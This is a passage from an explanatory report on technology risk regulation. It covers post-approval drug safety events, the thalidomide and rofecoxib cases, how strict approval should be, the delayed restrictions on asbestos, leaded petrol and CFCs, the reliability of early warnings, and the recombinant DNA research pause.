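The exercise can also make people overestimate a danger, which Carpenter and colleagues call "hyperanxiety". They worry that an estimate could be inflated enough to make a regulator ban or delay a technology. This is most likely in the early rounds, when one bad figure has a large effect on the average. If four stories each produce an expected cost of $1 billion and a fifth produces a mistaken $30 billion, the average rises to $6.8 billion. After 49 stories at $1 billion, the same mistake would raise it to only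 about $1.6 billion.

The main protection is keeping the underwriters separate from the writers, and it fails if both groups are equally frightened. There is no actual event to correct the underwriters' figures, and the writers may favour dramatic stories or kinds of disaster they already understand. The underwriters may also underestimate the risk, because a detailed story is always less likely than the general kind of disaster it illustrates, and pricing only the stories leaves out the variants nobody wrote. Carpenter and colleagues argue that imagining the end of the world should not by itself lead to the strictest possible rule, and that each exercise should consider how people would respond to the disaster. A regulator could also test the underwriters on more common events, such as large cyberattacks, before relying on their figures for catastrophes.

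## What do medicines show about hazards found after approval and the cost of waiting?

Hazards found after release are best measured for medicines, because regulators record the date of every approval and every later warning. Medicines also show the harm that waiting can do, since some patients die while a useful drug is still under review.

### How often new hazards appear

Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. By February 2017, 32 percent had had at least one "postmarket safety event", according to HealthDay's *Postmarket Safety Events for 32 Percent of Novel Therapeutics* (2017). The 123 events included three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety announcements. A boxed warning is the most prominent warning on a drug's label and is used for risks such as death or serious injury.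 The median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years.

The trials behind most approvals were too small and too short to find such hazards. KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals Followed By Major Safety Actions* reports that the same research group had earlier found that most of the main trials had fewer than 1,000 patients and lasted six months or less. Even if none of 1,000 patients has a given side effect, the true risk could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, by the rule of three.

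Safety events were 3.8 times as frequent among psychiatric drugs as among other drugs, and about twice as frequent among biologics, which are medicines made from living cells or organisms. They were also 2.2 times as frequent among drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant based on an indirect sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, before anyone knows whether patients live longer.

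In *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications*, Lasser, Allen and colleagues (2002) studied 548 drugs approved from 1975 to 1999. By 2000, 56 of them (10.2 percent) had acquired a new boxed warning or been withdrawn for safety reasons. Many of the others had been on sale for only a few years and could still be given a warning or withdrawn. Allowing for this, Lasser and colleagues estimated that a new drug had a 20 percent chance of a new boxed warning or withdrawal within 25 years. Half of the withdrawals came within two years of a drug's introduction, but half of the warnings and withdrawals combined took up to seven years. Pemoline, a stimulant, was on sale for almost 23 years before its label carried a boxed warning about liver damage. *Safety of drugs not known for years, study says* (2002) reports the FDA's reply that the analysis overstated the problem.

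*Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026), the latest large study, covers 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019, of which 23.2 percent had a later safety action. Only 1.4 percent left the market for safety reasons, according to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*.

A 2007 law gave the FDA more power to require studies and label changes after approval. Among drugs with a safety action in their first five years, the median time from approval to that action fell from 3.1 years before the law took effect to 1.8 years after. The share of drugs with a safety action in those five years also fell, from 20.7 to 14.4 percent, though that difference could be due to chance. Doernberg and colleagues caution that other changes over the same period may explain the results.

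### What a safety event proves

A safety event shows that a regulator recognised a risk, but not how many people the drug injured or whether it did more harm than good. In *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017), Downing said he could not determine from his analysis whether the "right number" of events was being found.

One difficulty is that people find more hazards when they look harder. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, examined 52 cancer drugs approved from 2011 to 2020. They counted ordinary label warnings, which Downing left out, and found that 69 percent of the drugs had a later safety action. These included 12 of the 13 drugs for which the studies required to confirm benefit also had to analyse safety, and 24 of the other 39. The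 extra analysis may have uncovered more hazards, or the FDA may have asked for it when a drug already looked dangerous.

Some warnings may be false alarms. Regranex, a gel for skin wounds, carried a boxed warning about cancer. *Safety of up to 140 Daily Applications of Recombinant Human Platelet‐Derived Growth Factor* describes a later analysis with longer follow-up that found no clear increase in new cancers. But among the heaviest users, cancer deaths could have been anywhere from 20 percent lower to more than seven times higher, so the analysis did not rule out harm. The article also notes that the FDA needs much stronger grounds to remove a boxed warning than to add one. Over a decade, drug labels gained 65 boxed warnings and lost nine.

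Withdrawals are an even poorer measure of danger. They are rare, and *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* points out that they can depend on factors other than safety. Bindel and Seifert (2026), in *US postmarketed drug removals*, count 166 drugs that left the American market between 1955 and 2026. Manufacturers chose to stop selling 88 of them, often for commercial reasons. The maker of the anaesthetic thiopental discontinued it because prisons were using it in executions. There are also more chances to detect the harms of popular drugs, because more people take them.

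Official counts can also understate harm. Lasser and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 10 percent of adverse reactions reach the FDA's voluntary reporting system. They also report that nearly 20 million Americans had already used at least one of the five dangerous drugs withdrawn in the year from September 1997. Doctors may also prescribe a drug to people it was never meant for. Cisapride was a heartburn drug for adults, but many paediatricians gave it to infants, 24 of whom reportedly died.

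### Thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. By 1960 West Germans were taking a million doses a day, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* (2011), and doctors were recommending the drug for morning sickness.

In 1961 the paediatrician Widukind Lenz sent questionnaires to the parents of babies with severe malformations. About 20 percent of the mothers reported taking thalidomide, but when he asked about the drug by name, half of the mothers did. As *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* recounts, he told the manufacturer on 15 November 1961 that he suspected the drug, and it left the West German market the same month. It had injured about 5,000 children in West Germany, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in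 post-thalidomide West Germany*. Worldwide estimates range from about 8,000 to more than 10,000.

In the United States, the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide in September 1960. The law then gave the FDA 60 days to object to a new drug, and the reviewer, Frances Kelsey, objected repeatedly because the company had too little evidence of safety. In February 1961 she read that British patients taking thalidomide had suffered nerve damage, so she asked for proof that the drug would not harm a fetus. Merrell gave up its application four months after the drug was withdrawn in Germany, as Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* reports.

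Merrell had already supplied thalidomide tablets to 1,267 doctors in the United States for what it called a trial, and about 20,000 patients took them. The FDA later identified 17 American children with birth defects from the drug, ten of them linked to Merrell's tablets.

Kelsey's delay did patients little harm, since other sedatives were available, and it spared the United States a disaster. But it worked partly because other countries had not waited, and the drug's use in West Germany revealed the birth defects. If every country had held the drug back, researchers could have discovered them only through better tests or a smaller number of injured children.

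The American restriction could also be lifted. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy, on condition that women who could become pregnant took regular pregnancy tests and used two forms of contraception.

### Rofecoxib

Merck launched rofecoxib, a painkiller for arthritis sold as Vioxx, in 1999. In 2000 a large trial found more heart attacks among patients taking it than among patients taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck suggested that naproxen might be protecting the heart, and the trial could not settle the question because it had no placebo group. A later trial compared rofecoxib with a placebo to test whether it could prevent growths in the bowel. It found about twice the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events among patients on the drug, and Merck withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004.

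This kind of harm is hard to notice because heart attacks are common anyway. Suppose a drug raises patients' risk of having one in a given year from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100. A doctor with 50 patients on the drug would see about one heart attack a year instead of one every two years, which would hardly arouse suspicion. Yet a million users would suffer 10,000 extra heart attacks a year. Thalidomide, by contrast, caused malformations so unusual that a cluster of cases led doctors to look for a cause.

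*Annotation analysis for testing drug safety signals using unstructured clinical notes* describes the outcry over rofecoxib, which had stayed on sale for years despite hints of its side effects. A 2007 law required the FDA to build a national system for finding drug risks in health records, and the agency began building it, under the name Sentinel, in 2008. Such post-market surveillance can compare heart attack rates among many patients, so it does not depend on individual doctors noticing and reporting a pattern.

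### Would slower uptake have prevented injuries?

If regulators can discover a hazard only after a certain number of people have taken a drug, selling it more slowly delays the injuries without reducing their number. Suppose a side effect harms 1 patient in 10,000 and regulators notice it after 20 cases, which takes 200,000 patients. Reaching that many takes about ten weeks at a million new patients a year and four years at 50,000 a year, but 20 people are injured either way.

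The speed of a drug's rollout matters when there is a delay between the injuries and the response. If regulators need another six months to confirm the problem and stop sales, 500,000 more patients take the drug in the fast case and 50 more are injured, compared with two or three more injuries in the slow case. Speed also matters when harms take years to appear in each patient. The case for a slow start is therefore strongest for drugs with delayed effects, or where surveillance is slow. Faster surveillance provides some of the same protection without making anyone wait for treatment.

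Doernberg and colleagues found evidence that a drug's hazards are discovered sooner when more patients use it. Among drugs approved after October 2013, those for rare diseases took about eight times as long as others to reach a first safety action, which they think is likely because hazards are hard to detect among so few patients. *Longitudinal changes in the relative toxicity of FDA-approved oncology therapeutics* found that early reports of cancer trials tend to understate a drug's harm relative to the treatment it is compared with. It recommends scheduling safety reviews by how much patients have used a drug rather than by how much time has passed.

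### The price of a stricter law

In 1962, the thalidomide disaster led Congress to require manufacturers to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The same law ended automatic approval when the FDA failed to object in time. The FDA approved an average of 46.2 new drugs a year before the law and 15.7 a year in the decade after it.

The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) argued in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* that the law had done patients more harm than good, because the lost benefits of drugs that never reached the market far outweighed the savings from keeping useless ones off it. Critics of drug lag pointed out that some medicines reached British patients years before American ones.

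The dispute is about what the 30 or so missing drugs a year would have been worth. Patients lost little if most were ineffective or close copies of existing medicines, but they lost a lot if even a few would have saved many lives. Peltzman inferred the value of drugs largely from what people had been willing to buy. That is weak evidence, because buyers often cannot tell whether a drug works, and rofecoxib sold very well despite its dangers. Counting the dangerous drugs kept off the market is no better, because it ignores the patients who went without good ones. Those patients are much harder to identify than people injured by a drug.

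### Do faster reviews let more hazards through?

In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to charge companies fees to pay for quicker reviews, and the agency accepted deadlines in return. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) found 26.7 new boxed warnings or withdrawals per 100 drugs approved after the law, compared with 21.2 per 100 approved before it. This doesn't prove that faster reviews caused the increase, because the drugs and the effort put into finding side effects also changed.

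Other researchers have compared individual drugs. The economist Mary Olson (2008) linked faster reviews to more reports of serious side effects, but Henry Grabowski and Richard Wang (2008) found no such link. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) found more safety problems among drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline. FDA staff challenged their data, and the researchers published corrected results.

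Downing's later figures fit the idea that rushing to meet a deadline matters more than reviewing a drug quickly. Safety events were 1.9 times as frequent among drugs approved close to the deadline, but less than half as frequent among drugs approved in under 200 days, probably because some drugs are submitted with clear evidence of safety, which makes them quick to review. Similarly, Doernberg and colleagues found that drugs whose review took more than 400 days faced a safety action sooner than others. Reviewers spend longer on doubtful drugs, so comparing fast and slow reviews gives only weak evidence of what would happen if every review took longer.

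### How strict should approval be?

Lasser and colleagues recommend a higher standard for a new drug when a safe and effective treatment already exists, or when the disease is mild. In those cases, patients lose little by waiting. Evidence on withdrawn drugs supports this recommendation. Of the 32 drugs approved between 1975 and 2009 and later withdrawn for safety reasons, very few offered clearly unique benefits, according to The Hospitalist.

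In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated how strict drug trials should be. Trials conventionally accept a 2.5 percent chance that a useless drug will pass. A stricter limit keeps out more useless drugs but rejects more good ones. For each disease, Isakov and colleagues chose the limit that minimises the total expected harm from both mistakes, given how deadly the disease is. They concluded that the conventional limit is much too strict for cancers such as pancreatic cancer, which kill quickly and have few treatments, and may be too lax for less deadly conditions.

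How much risk of approving a useless drug regulators should accept depends on the disease. Suppose that half of 100 drugs work, that a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of passing its trial, and that trials are large enough to give a drug that works an 80 percent chance. Regulators would then approve 40 good drugs and about one useless one. If they accepted a 20 percent chance of passing a useless drug, with trials of the same size, they would approve about 49 good drugs and 10 useless ones, or about nine more of each. The looser limit is worth adopting if missing a good drug is worse than approving a useless one, as it may be for a patient with months to live. For a mild rash, approving a useless drug is more likely to be the worse mistake.

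The calculation requires an estimate of the harm done by a useless drug, which is the least certain number at the time of approval. It also treats approval as final, although regulators can keep collecting evidence afterward.

### Approving a drug while studying it

Karl Claxton and colleagues, who developed methods for Britain's health service, say a health agency can approve a treatment, approve it while requiring further research, allow it "only in research", or reject it. Simon Eckermann and Andrew Willan compare the second and third of these options, which they call "adopt and trial" and "delay and trial". Both groups estimate the value of information and consider whether patients should have the treatment while the evidence comes in.

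Suppose 10,000 patients a year will need treatment over the next ten years. There is a 60 percent chance that a new drug gives each of them one more year of healthy life than the existing treatment, and a 40 percent chance that it gives each of them one year less. A two-year study would show which is true. The table leaves out the cost of the study and the few patients in it.

| Policy | Expected gain in healthy years |
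|---|---|
| Approve without a study | 100,000 × 0.2 = 20,000 |
| Allow only in research, then decide | 0.6 × 80,000 = 48,000 |
| Approve, study, and stop if the result is bad | 20,000 × 0.2 + 48,000 = 52,000 |
| The same, but half of the use continues after a bad result | 52,000 − 0.4 × 40,000 = 36,000 |

Approving the drug during the study is best if the agency can stop its use afterwards, because patients in the first two years can expect to benefit. Allowing the drug only in research is better if more than an eighth of the use would continue after a bad result, or if approval would make the study impossible, for instance because patients who can get the drug from their own doctor refuse to join a trial that might assign them to the old treatment. If the chance that the drug works were only 40 percent, patients in the first two years could expect to lose by taking it, so the agency should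 wait even if it could stop the drug's use at once.

Restricting the drug to research would do less good than approving it without a study if the study took more than about six years and eight months.

American regulators often ask for more research when they approve a drug. The FDA required at least one later study for 97 of 110 drugs it approved from 2009 to 2012, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics approved by the US Food and Drug Administration*. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of studies supporting each approval has declined since 2016, so more of the learning may now be happening after approval.

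The FDA does reverse some of these decisions, but the time it takes varies greatly. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* describes two cases. The FDA gave accelerated approval to bevacizumab (Avastin) for advanced breast cancer in 2008 and revoked it in 2011, after a further trial failed to show that women lived longer. It approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011 and did not withdraw approval until 2023. Of the 52 cancer drugs that Mooghali and colleagues studied, 33 had gained full approval for their original use, 11 had lost approval for that use, and eight cases were still unresolved.

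### Where the comparison with other technologies breaks down

Drugs mostly harm the people who take them or, in the case of thalidomide, their children. New injuries usually stop soon after sales do. Antibiotics are an exception because heavy use breeds resistant bacteria that can infect people who never took them. Stopping sales is also fairly easy because drugs come from a few known manufacturers and pass through pharmacies, whereas a technology that people can copy for themselves can't be cut off at a few suppliers.

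Drugs are also unusually easy to study. Researchers can give a drug to some patients and a placebo to others, and what happens to one patient rarely affects another. Comparison with a placebo group finally settled the argument over rofecoxib. Researchers can't run that kind of trial on a pollutant that spreads through the whole atmosphere, because everyone is exposed.

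## Why were asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs restricted so late?

Unlike modern medicines, asbestos, leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans) spread around the world before anyone had compared exposed and unexposed people. Each was in use for about half a century or longer before governments restricted it effectively.

The delay came partly from ignorance, when nobody had reason to suspect the harm, and partly from inaction, when people knew of the harm and did too little about it. A slower rollout limits the damage in both cases, but further evidence remedies only ignorance. The European Environment Agency collected histories of this kind in *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) and a second volume with the same title (2013). In its conclusions to the first, the agency distinguishes consequences that nobody could have foreseen from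 warnings that people ignored.

| | Asbestos (Britain) | Leaded petrol (United States) | CFCs (worldwide) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wide use | 1880s | 1923 | 1930s |
| First credible warning | 1898 | 1922 | 1974 |
| Strong evidence | 1930 for lung scarring, 1955–64 for cancers | From about 1965 | 1985 |
| First effective restriction | 1969, in factories | Mid-1970s | 1989, but 1978 for American spray cans |
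| Near-complete end | 1999 | 1986 (2021 worldwide) | 2010 |
| Years in use before any warning | About 20 | 0 | About 44 |
| Years from warning to strong evidence | 32 | About 43 | 11 |
| Years from strong evidence to restriction | 39 | About 10 | 4 |

The years between a credible warning and strong evidence are hard to classify, because how long the evidence took depended partly on how hard people tried to test the warning.

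### Asbestos

In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker with lung disease who said he was the last survivor of ten people in his workroom. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that factories were now taking more care over dust. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, point out that nobody checked the nine deaths or examined the man's surviving colleagues.

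By 1918 American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers because of the risk to their health. British inspectors did not survey asbestos workers' health until the late 1920s, although a survey of only 363 people was enough to show the harm. Two thirds of those who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, compared with none of those who had worked with it for less than four years.

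A slower rollout would therefore not have brought this knowledge any sooner. The inspectors needed a few hundred people with long exposure, and even a small industry could have supplied them. But with a slower rollout, fewer workers would have been sick by the time the inspectors looked. An earlier survey would have helped more, and Gee and Greenberg think one was possible soon after the first warnings.

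In 1931 the survey led to the world's first rules on asbestos dust. The rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process, leaving out the builders and insulation workers who often breathed more dust than factory workers did. The authorities brought only two prosecutions under the rules before 1969.

Evidence linking asbestos to cancer came next. In 1953 the manufacturer Turner Brothers asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study its workers in Rochdale. He found that those with at least 20 years' exposure had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer, and published the result in 1955 although the company's directors tried to suppress it. In 1960 researchers in South Africa described 47 people with mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. They found that 45 had been exposed to asbestos, including some who had played on waste dumps as children.

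Irving Selikoff, an American doctor, could not get an asbestos company's records, so he used a trade union's. Of 392 workers with at least 20 years' exposure, 339 had asbestosis, and the group's lung cancer rate was seven times normal. By the time he published in 1964, most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma.

Asbestos cancers take so long to appear that the evidence always seemed out of date. Lung cancer typically appeared 20 to 25 years after first exposure, and mesothelioma about 40 years after. By then factories had usually become less dusty, so manufacturers could say that the danger was past, and nobody could test that claim for another few decades. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". Murray had also argued in 1906 that the danger was past, and in 1964 researchers studying the Rochdale factory suggested that its special hazards might have disappeared completely.

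Healthy pensioners also gave false reassurance. When Gee visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union safety adviser, workers pointed to the retired colleagues who still came to the annual party, a group that excluded those who had died.

From the mid-1960s, the delay in restricting asbestos was mostly due to inaction. Asbestos imports into European Union countries peaked in the mid-1970s, a decade after experts had accepted the link with mesothelioma. British rules introduced in 1969 tightened the limits on factory dust but took no account of cancer, and the epidemiologist Julian Peto later calculated that one worker in ten would still get asbestosis at the permitted level. One Dutch study estimated that a ban in 1965, instead of 1993, would have prevented 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected in the Netherlands. Greenpeace commissioned that study, but any reasonable estimate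 would be large, given how much asbestos Europeans installed in those years.

An earlier ban would have had drawbacks too. Asbestos protected buildings from fire, and in 1967 *The Lancet*, a medical journal, argued that it could save more lives than it endangered. But some American oil refineries had been using mineral wool for insulation since the 1940s, and substitutes existed for most uses by the 1970s. Regulators could have restricted those uses first and allowed asbestos where nothing else worked.

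Britain banned all forms of asbestos in 1999, and the European Union gave its members until 2005 to do the same. In 2024, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule banning chrysotile, the last type still imported into the country. Some other countries still mine and use chrysotile.

### Leaded petrol

Doctors had known since Roman times that lead damages the mind, but it was unclear whether the small amounts that leaded petrol would add to street air would harm the public. General Motors wanted an additive to stop its engines "knocking", or igniting fuel too early, and its chemist Thomas Midgley found that tetraethyl lead worked. In 1922, before the additive was widely sold, another chemist warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would collect along busy roads. Midgley replied that the company had no experimental data, but that the average street would probably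 be free of detectable lead. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, cite his reply as an example of confident reassurance without evidence.

In October 1924 five workers making the lead additive for petrol at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey died within days of one another, and 35 others had severe neurological symptoms. At least six more workers had died at two other plants. New York State banned the sale of leaded petrol, and in May 1925 the Surgeon General, the head of the Public Health Service, called a conference.

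Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist who spoke first for the industry, said there was no evidence of a risk to the public. Several public health scientists answered that the manufacturers should have to show that the product was safe. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before anyone noticed. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official who was also a paid consultant to the manufacturer, the Ethyl Corporation, argued that 27 months of public use should already have revealed any poisonings.

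But lead builds up in the body over years, and Hayhurst relied on health statistics that officials had collected for other purposes. Nobody had followed a group of exposed people to see whether they became ill.

The Ethyl Corporation then suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. The committee took seven months and examined 252 people, including drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that wider use or longer exposure might produce different results, and urged the government to continue the research. Sales resumed, and the Public Health Service never did that research. For the next 40 years, the Ethyl Corporation and General Motors carried out and paid for every study of the additive.

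The United States paused sales of leaded petrol, but far too briefly to learn about a poison that accumulates over years. When the pause ended, no rule made the growth of sales depend on the studies the committee had asked for. By the late 1930s most American petrol contained lead.

Kehoe, whose laboratory the industry had paid for, became the leading authority on the subject. He compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same plant and found lead in both groups. He concluded that lead was naturally present in the body and could not be very harmful. After critics objected that the second group had also breathed the fumes, he tested farmers in a remote village outside Mexico City, found lead there too, and took it as further support for his view.

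From the 1960s, independent scientists, including the geochemist Clair Patterson, challenged that conclusion by showing that people carried hundreds of times as much lead as their preindustrial ancestors. Kehoe's "normal" level was common because nearly everyone had been exposed. In 1966 Patterson told the US Congress that health agencies were betraying their duty by working with industry to decide whether a product was dangerous, as the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* recounts.

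A slower rollout of leaded petrol could have revealed its harm sooner. Low doses of lead make children slightly less able to learn and concentrate, but no doctor can detect this effect in a single child. Researchers have to compare children who have breathed more lead with otherwise similar children who have breathed less. If the government had allowed leaded petrol in only a few states for ten years, researchers could have made this comparison. Lead from paint and water pipes would have made the results less clear, and someone independent would still have had to measure the effects.

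Delaying leaded petrol would probably have done fairly little harm, because petrol could be blended with alcohol instead. In 1921 Midgley drove a car from Dayton to Indianapolis on petrol containing 30 percent alcohol and praised the fuel to other engineers. After General Motors invested in lead, he and his superior denied that any alternative existed. Alcohol was more expensive, but US government tests in 1933 found that a 20 percent blend performed almost exactly as well as leaded petrol.

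American regulators finally acted on leaded petrol in the 1970s, and health was only one of their reasons. Car makers were about to fit catalytic converters to clean exhaust, and lead ruins the platinum inside them. The Oxford Lead Symposium explains that the EPA also based its rules on health, in case someone invented a converter that lead did not damage. The industry challenged the rules in court and lost. Environmental History dates the end of leaded petrol to 1986 in the United States and 2000 in Europe. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

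Children's blood lead levels fell within a few years after cars stopped emitting lead. But governments could not reverse the damage to children who had already grown up exposed to it, and much of the lead is still in the soil.

### CFCs

Midgley also led the invention of CFCs around 1930. Earlier refrigerators had used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people if they leaked. CFCs were neither flammable nor toxic in ordinary use, so they passed the safety tests people thought to apply at the time.

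CFCs are chemically stable, which made them safe in a kitchen but also makes them dangerous high in the atmosphere. NOAA's *Defining the Threat to the Ozone Layer* explains that air currents carry them to the stratosphere, where strong sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields life on the ground from ultraviolet radiation. Some of these gases can last for more than a century.

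For more than 40 years, nobody knew that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. Longer trials of refrigerators would not have revealed the harm, because it occurred many kilometres above the people using them. The discovery came out of research on other subjects. In 1970 and 1971 scientists began to worry that supersonic airliners would damage the ozone layer, according to the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could damage it too.

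That warning depended on progress in atmospheric chemistry, so a slower rollout would not have brought it forward. It might even have delayed the warning a little, because researchers could measure CFCs in the air only after people had released enough of them. But a slower rollout would have reduced the harm. If releases grew by 10 percent a year, about half of all the CFCs released by 1974 would date from the previous seven years, and starting ten years later on the same path would have cut that total by about 60 percent.

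In 1930 nobody had a reason to introduce CFCs slowly, because nobody had thought that they might damage the ozone layer. The known dangers of the older refrigerants favoured a quick switch.

Only a general rule could have helped, such as a limit on growth in the use of any substance that escapes in large quantities and stays in the environment for decades. Regulators could apply such a rule without knowing how a substance would cause harm. They would only need to know that nobody could remove it after its release. The rule's downside depends on how many harmless substances it would slow down for each one like CFCs, which *Late lessons* doesn't estimate.

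After 1974 governments acted much faster on CFCs than they had on asbestos or lead. Johnson & Johnson stopped using CFCs in its aerosols in 1977, and the United States banned CFCs as propellants in 1978, when the damage was still only predicted. *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle* (Morris, 2021) credits a petition with pushing the EPA to act before the science was certain. European countries made a voluntary agreement in 1979 to limit CFC production.

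In 1985 Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required cuts in CFCs, and in 1989 ministers meeting in Brussels accepted that CFCs needed to be phased out completely.

Accounts of the treaty differ on what persuaded governments. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, from the Washington policy institute IGSD, presents the treaty as an immediate response to the 1974 warning. The European Environment Agency has described the discovery of the ozone hole as the trigger. Mégie (2006) notes that more than a decade passed between the warning and international rules.

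Judging by the dates, both the theoretical warning and the discovery of the ozone hole mattered. Twenty nations signed a first ozone treaty in March 1985, two months before Farman's team published its measurements of the hole, but that treaty required no cuts. The theory had been enough to start talks and to get CFCs banned from spray cans, where they were easy to replace. Binding international limits on CFCs in refrigeration and other uses came only after the hole was discovered.

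Farman, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, attributed the outcome to "good fortune rather than good judgement". Even so, recovery is slow. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) estimated that ozone-depleting gases in the lower atmosphere peaked in 1992–94 and expected the ozone hole to disappear by the middle of this century. A 2022 scientific assessment moved the date to about 2066.

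### Are early warnings usually right?

These three histories make early warnings look very reliable because the European Environment Agency selected them from hazards that had proved real. All 14 case studies in its 2001 volume concern things that authorities had wrongly treated as harmless. Most of the writers had also taken part in the events they described. Farman wrote the chapter on CFCs, and Morris Greenberg, who co-wrote the one on asbestos, had helped to set up the first register of mesothelioma cases. The agency disclosed both how it chose the cases and the writers' involvement.

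Studying only products that proved dangerous can make early warnings look more reliable than they are. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 new products are dangerous, and that scientists raise early warnings about 40 of the dangerous ones and 190 of the harmless ones. A historian who studied only the dangerous products would find that 80 percent had drawn early warnings, but a regulator who looked at all the warnings would find that only 17 percent (40 out of 230) were correct. At that rate, a cheap precaution might still be worthwhile, but an expensive ban might not.

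The agency replied in 2001 that it had looked for false alarms and found no good ones. It had asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that turned out to be unnecessary. Some recommended a book containing about 25, but when the agency invited them to contribute the strongest half dozen, none did. The 2013 volume addressed this gap with a study of false alarms. Five of the 34 case studies across the two volumes describe precautionary action.

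For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that other writers had called needless regulation, most of them from a few books by critics. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted and later science gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the suspected risk did not exist. Their list of cases gives these totals.

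| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The science is still unsettled | 32 |
| People raised an alarm but no government regulated | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The 28 real risks include asbestos in schools and the destruction of the ozone layer, which critics were still dismissing as scares in the 1990s. So claims that regulators overreacted need checking as much as claims that a product is dangerous.

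But 4 out of 88 does not measure how often precaution is mistaken, because a case counts as a false alarm only if there is good evidence of harmlessness, which is very hard to obtain. At the time, the World Health Organization's cancer agency had placed only one substance in its "probably not carcinogenic" category. Among the cases that Hansen and Tickner judged to be either real risks or false alarms, 4 out of 32, or one in eight, were false alarms. If the unsettled cases were included and half of them proved to be false alarms, the figure would be 20 out of 64, or nearly a third. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify the cases differently, but they are confident that false alarms are rare.

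Two of the four false alarms were about food. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that caused bladder cancer in rats by a mechanism that does not seem to operate in people. American regulators were also slow to approve irradiating food to kill germs. In the third, the government encouraged farmers to plant extra maize in 1971 because it expected a crop disease to return and destroy much of the harvest.

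The fourth was a vaccination campaign, so the precaution was a rapid deployment. In early 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. One member of the government's advisory committee suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. Other officials thought distribution would take too long if they waited. In the 1957 pandemic, only about a quarter of the doses had reached patients before massive outbreaks began.

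About 40 million Americans received the vaccine, and the pandemic never came. Health officials suspended the campaign that December after finding that Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, was several times as common among vaccinated people. Storing the vaccine would have let officials decide later whether to use it, but many people could have died if the flu had spread quickly. Hansen and Tickner therefore do not think the decision to vaccinate was clearly wrong, given the evidence available at the time.

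Hansen and Tickner also argue that false alarms do less lasting damage because regulators can correct them quickly. That was true of the vaccine campaign, which lasted a few months, whereas people were still dying from asbestos decades after their exposure had ended. But correction can also be slow, as with the warning label on saccharin, which stayed for 23 years.

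## What was learned when research or deployment was paused?

In a few cases, scientists, companies or governments have delayed a technology before anyone had shown it was harmful. How much they learned depended more on what they did during the delay than on how long it lasted. A pause in planting genetically modified crops in Britain allowed time for a large field experiment, while a year-long halt in flu research produced new rules but hardly any new facts.

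### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and multiply it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. They mostly used *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Some worried that an altered strain might escape and spread cancer-causing genes or antibiotic resistance.

In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance they lacked, and inserting DNA from animal viruses. The eleven signatories acknowledged that they had no evidence of harm, but wanted the work to wait until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards and resolved some of the open questions.

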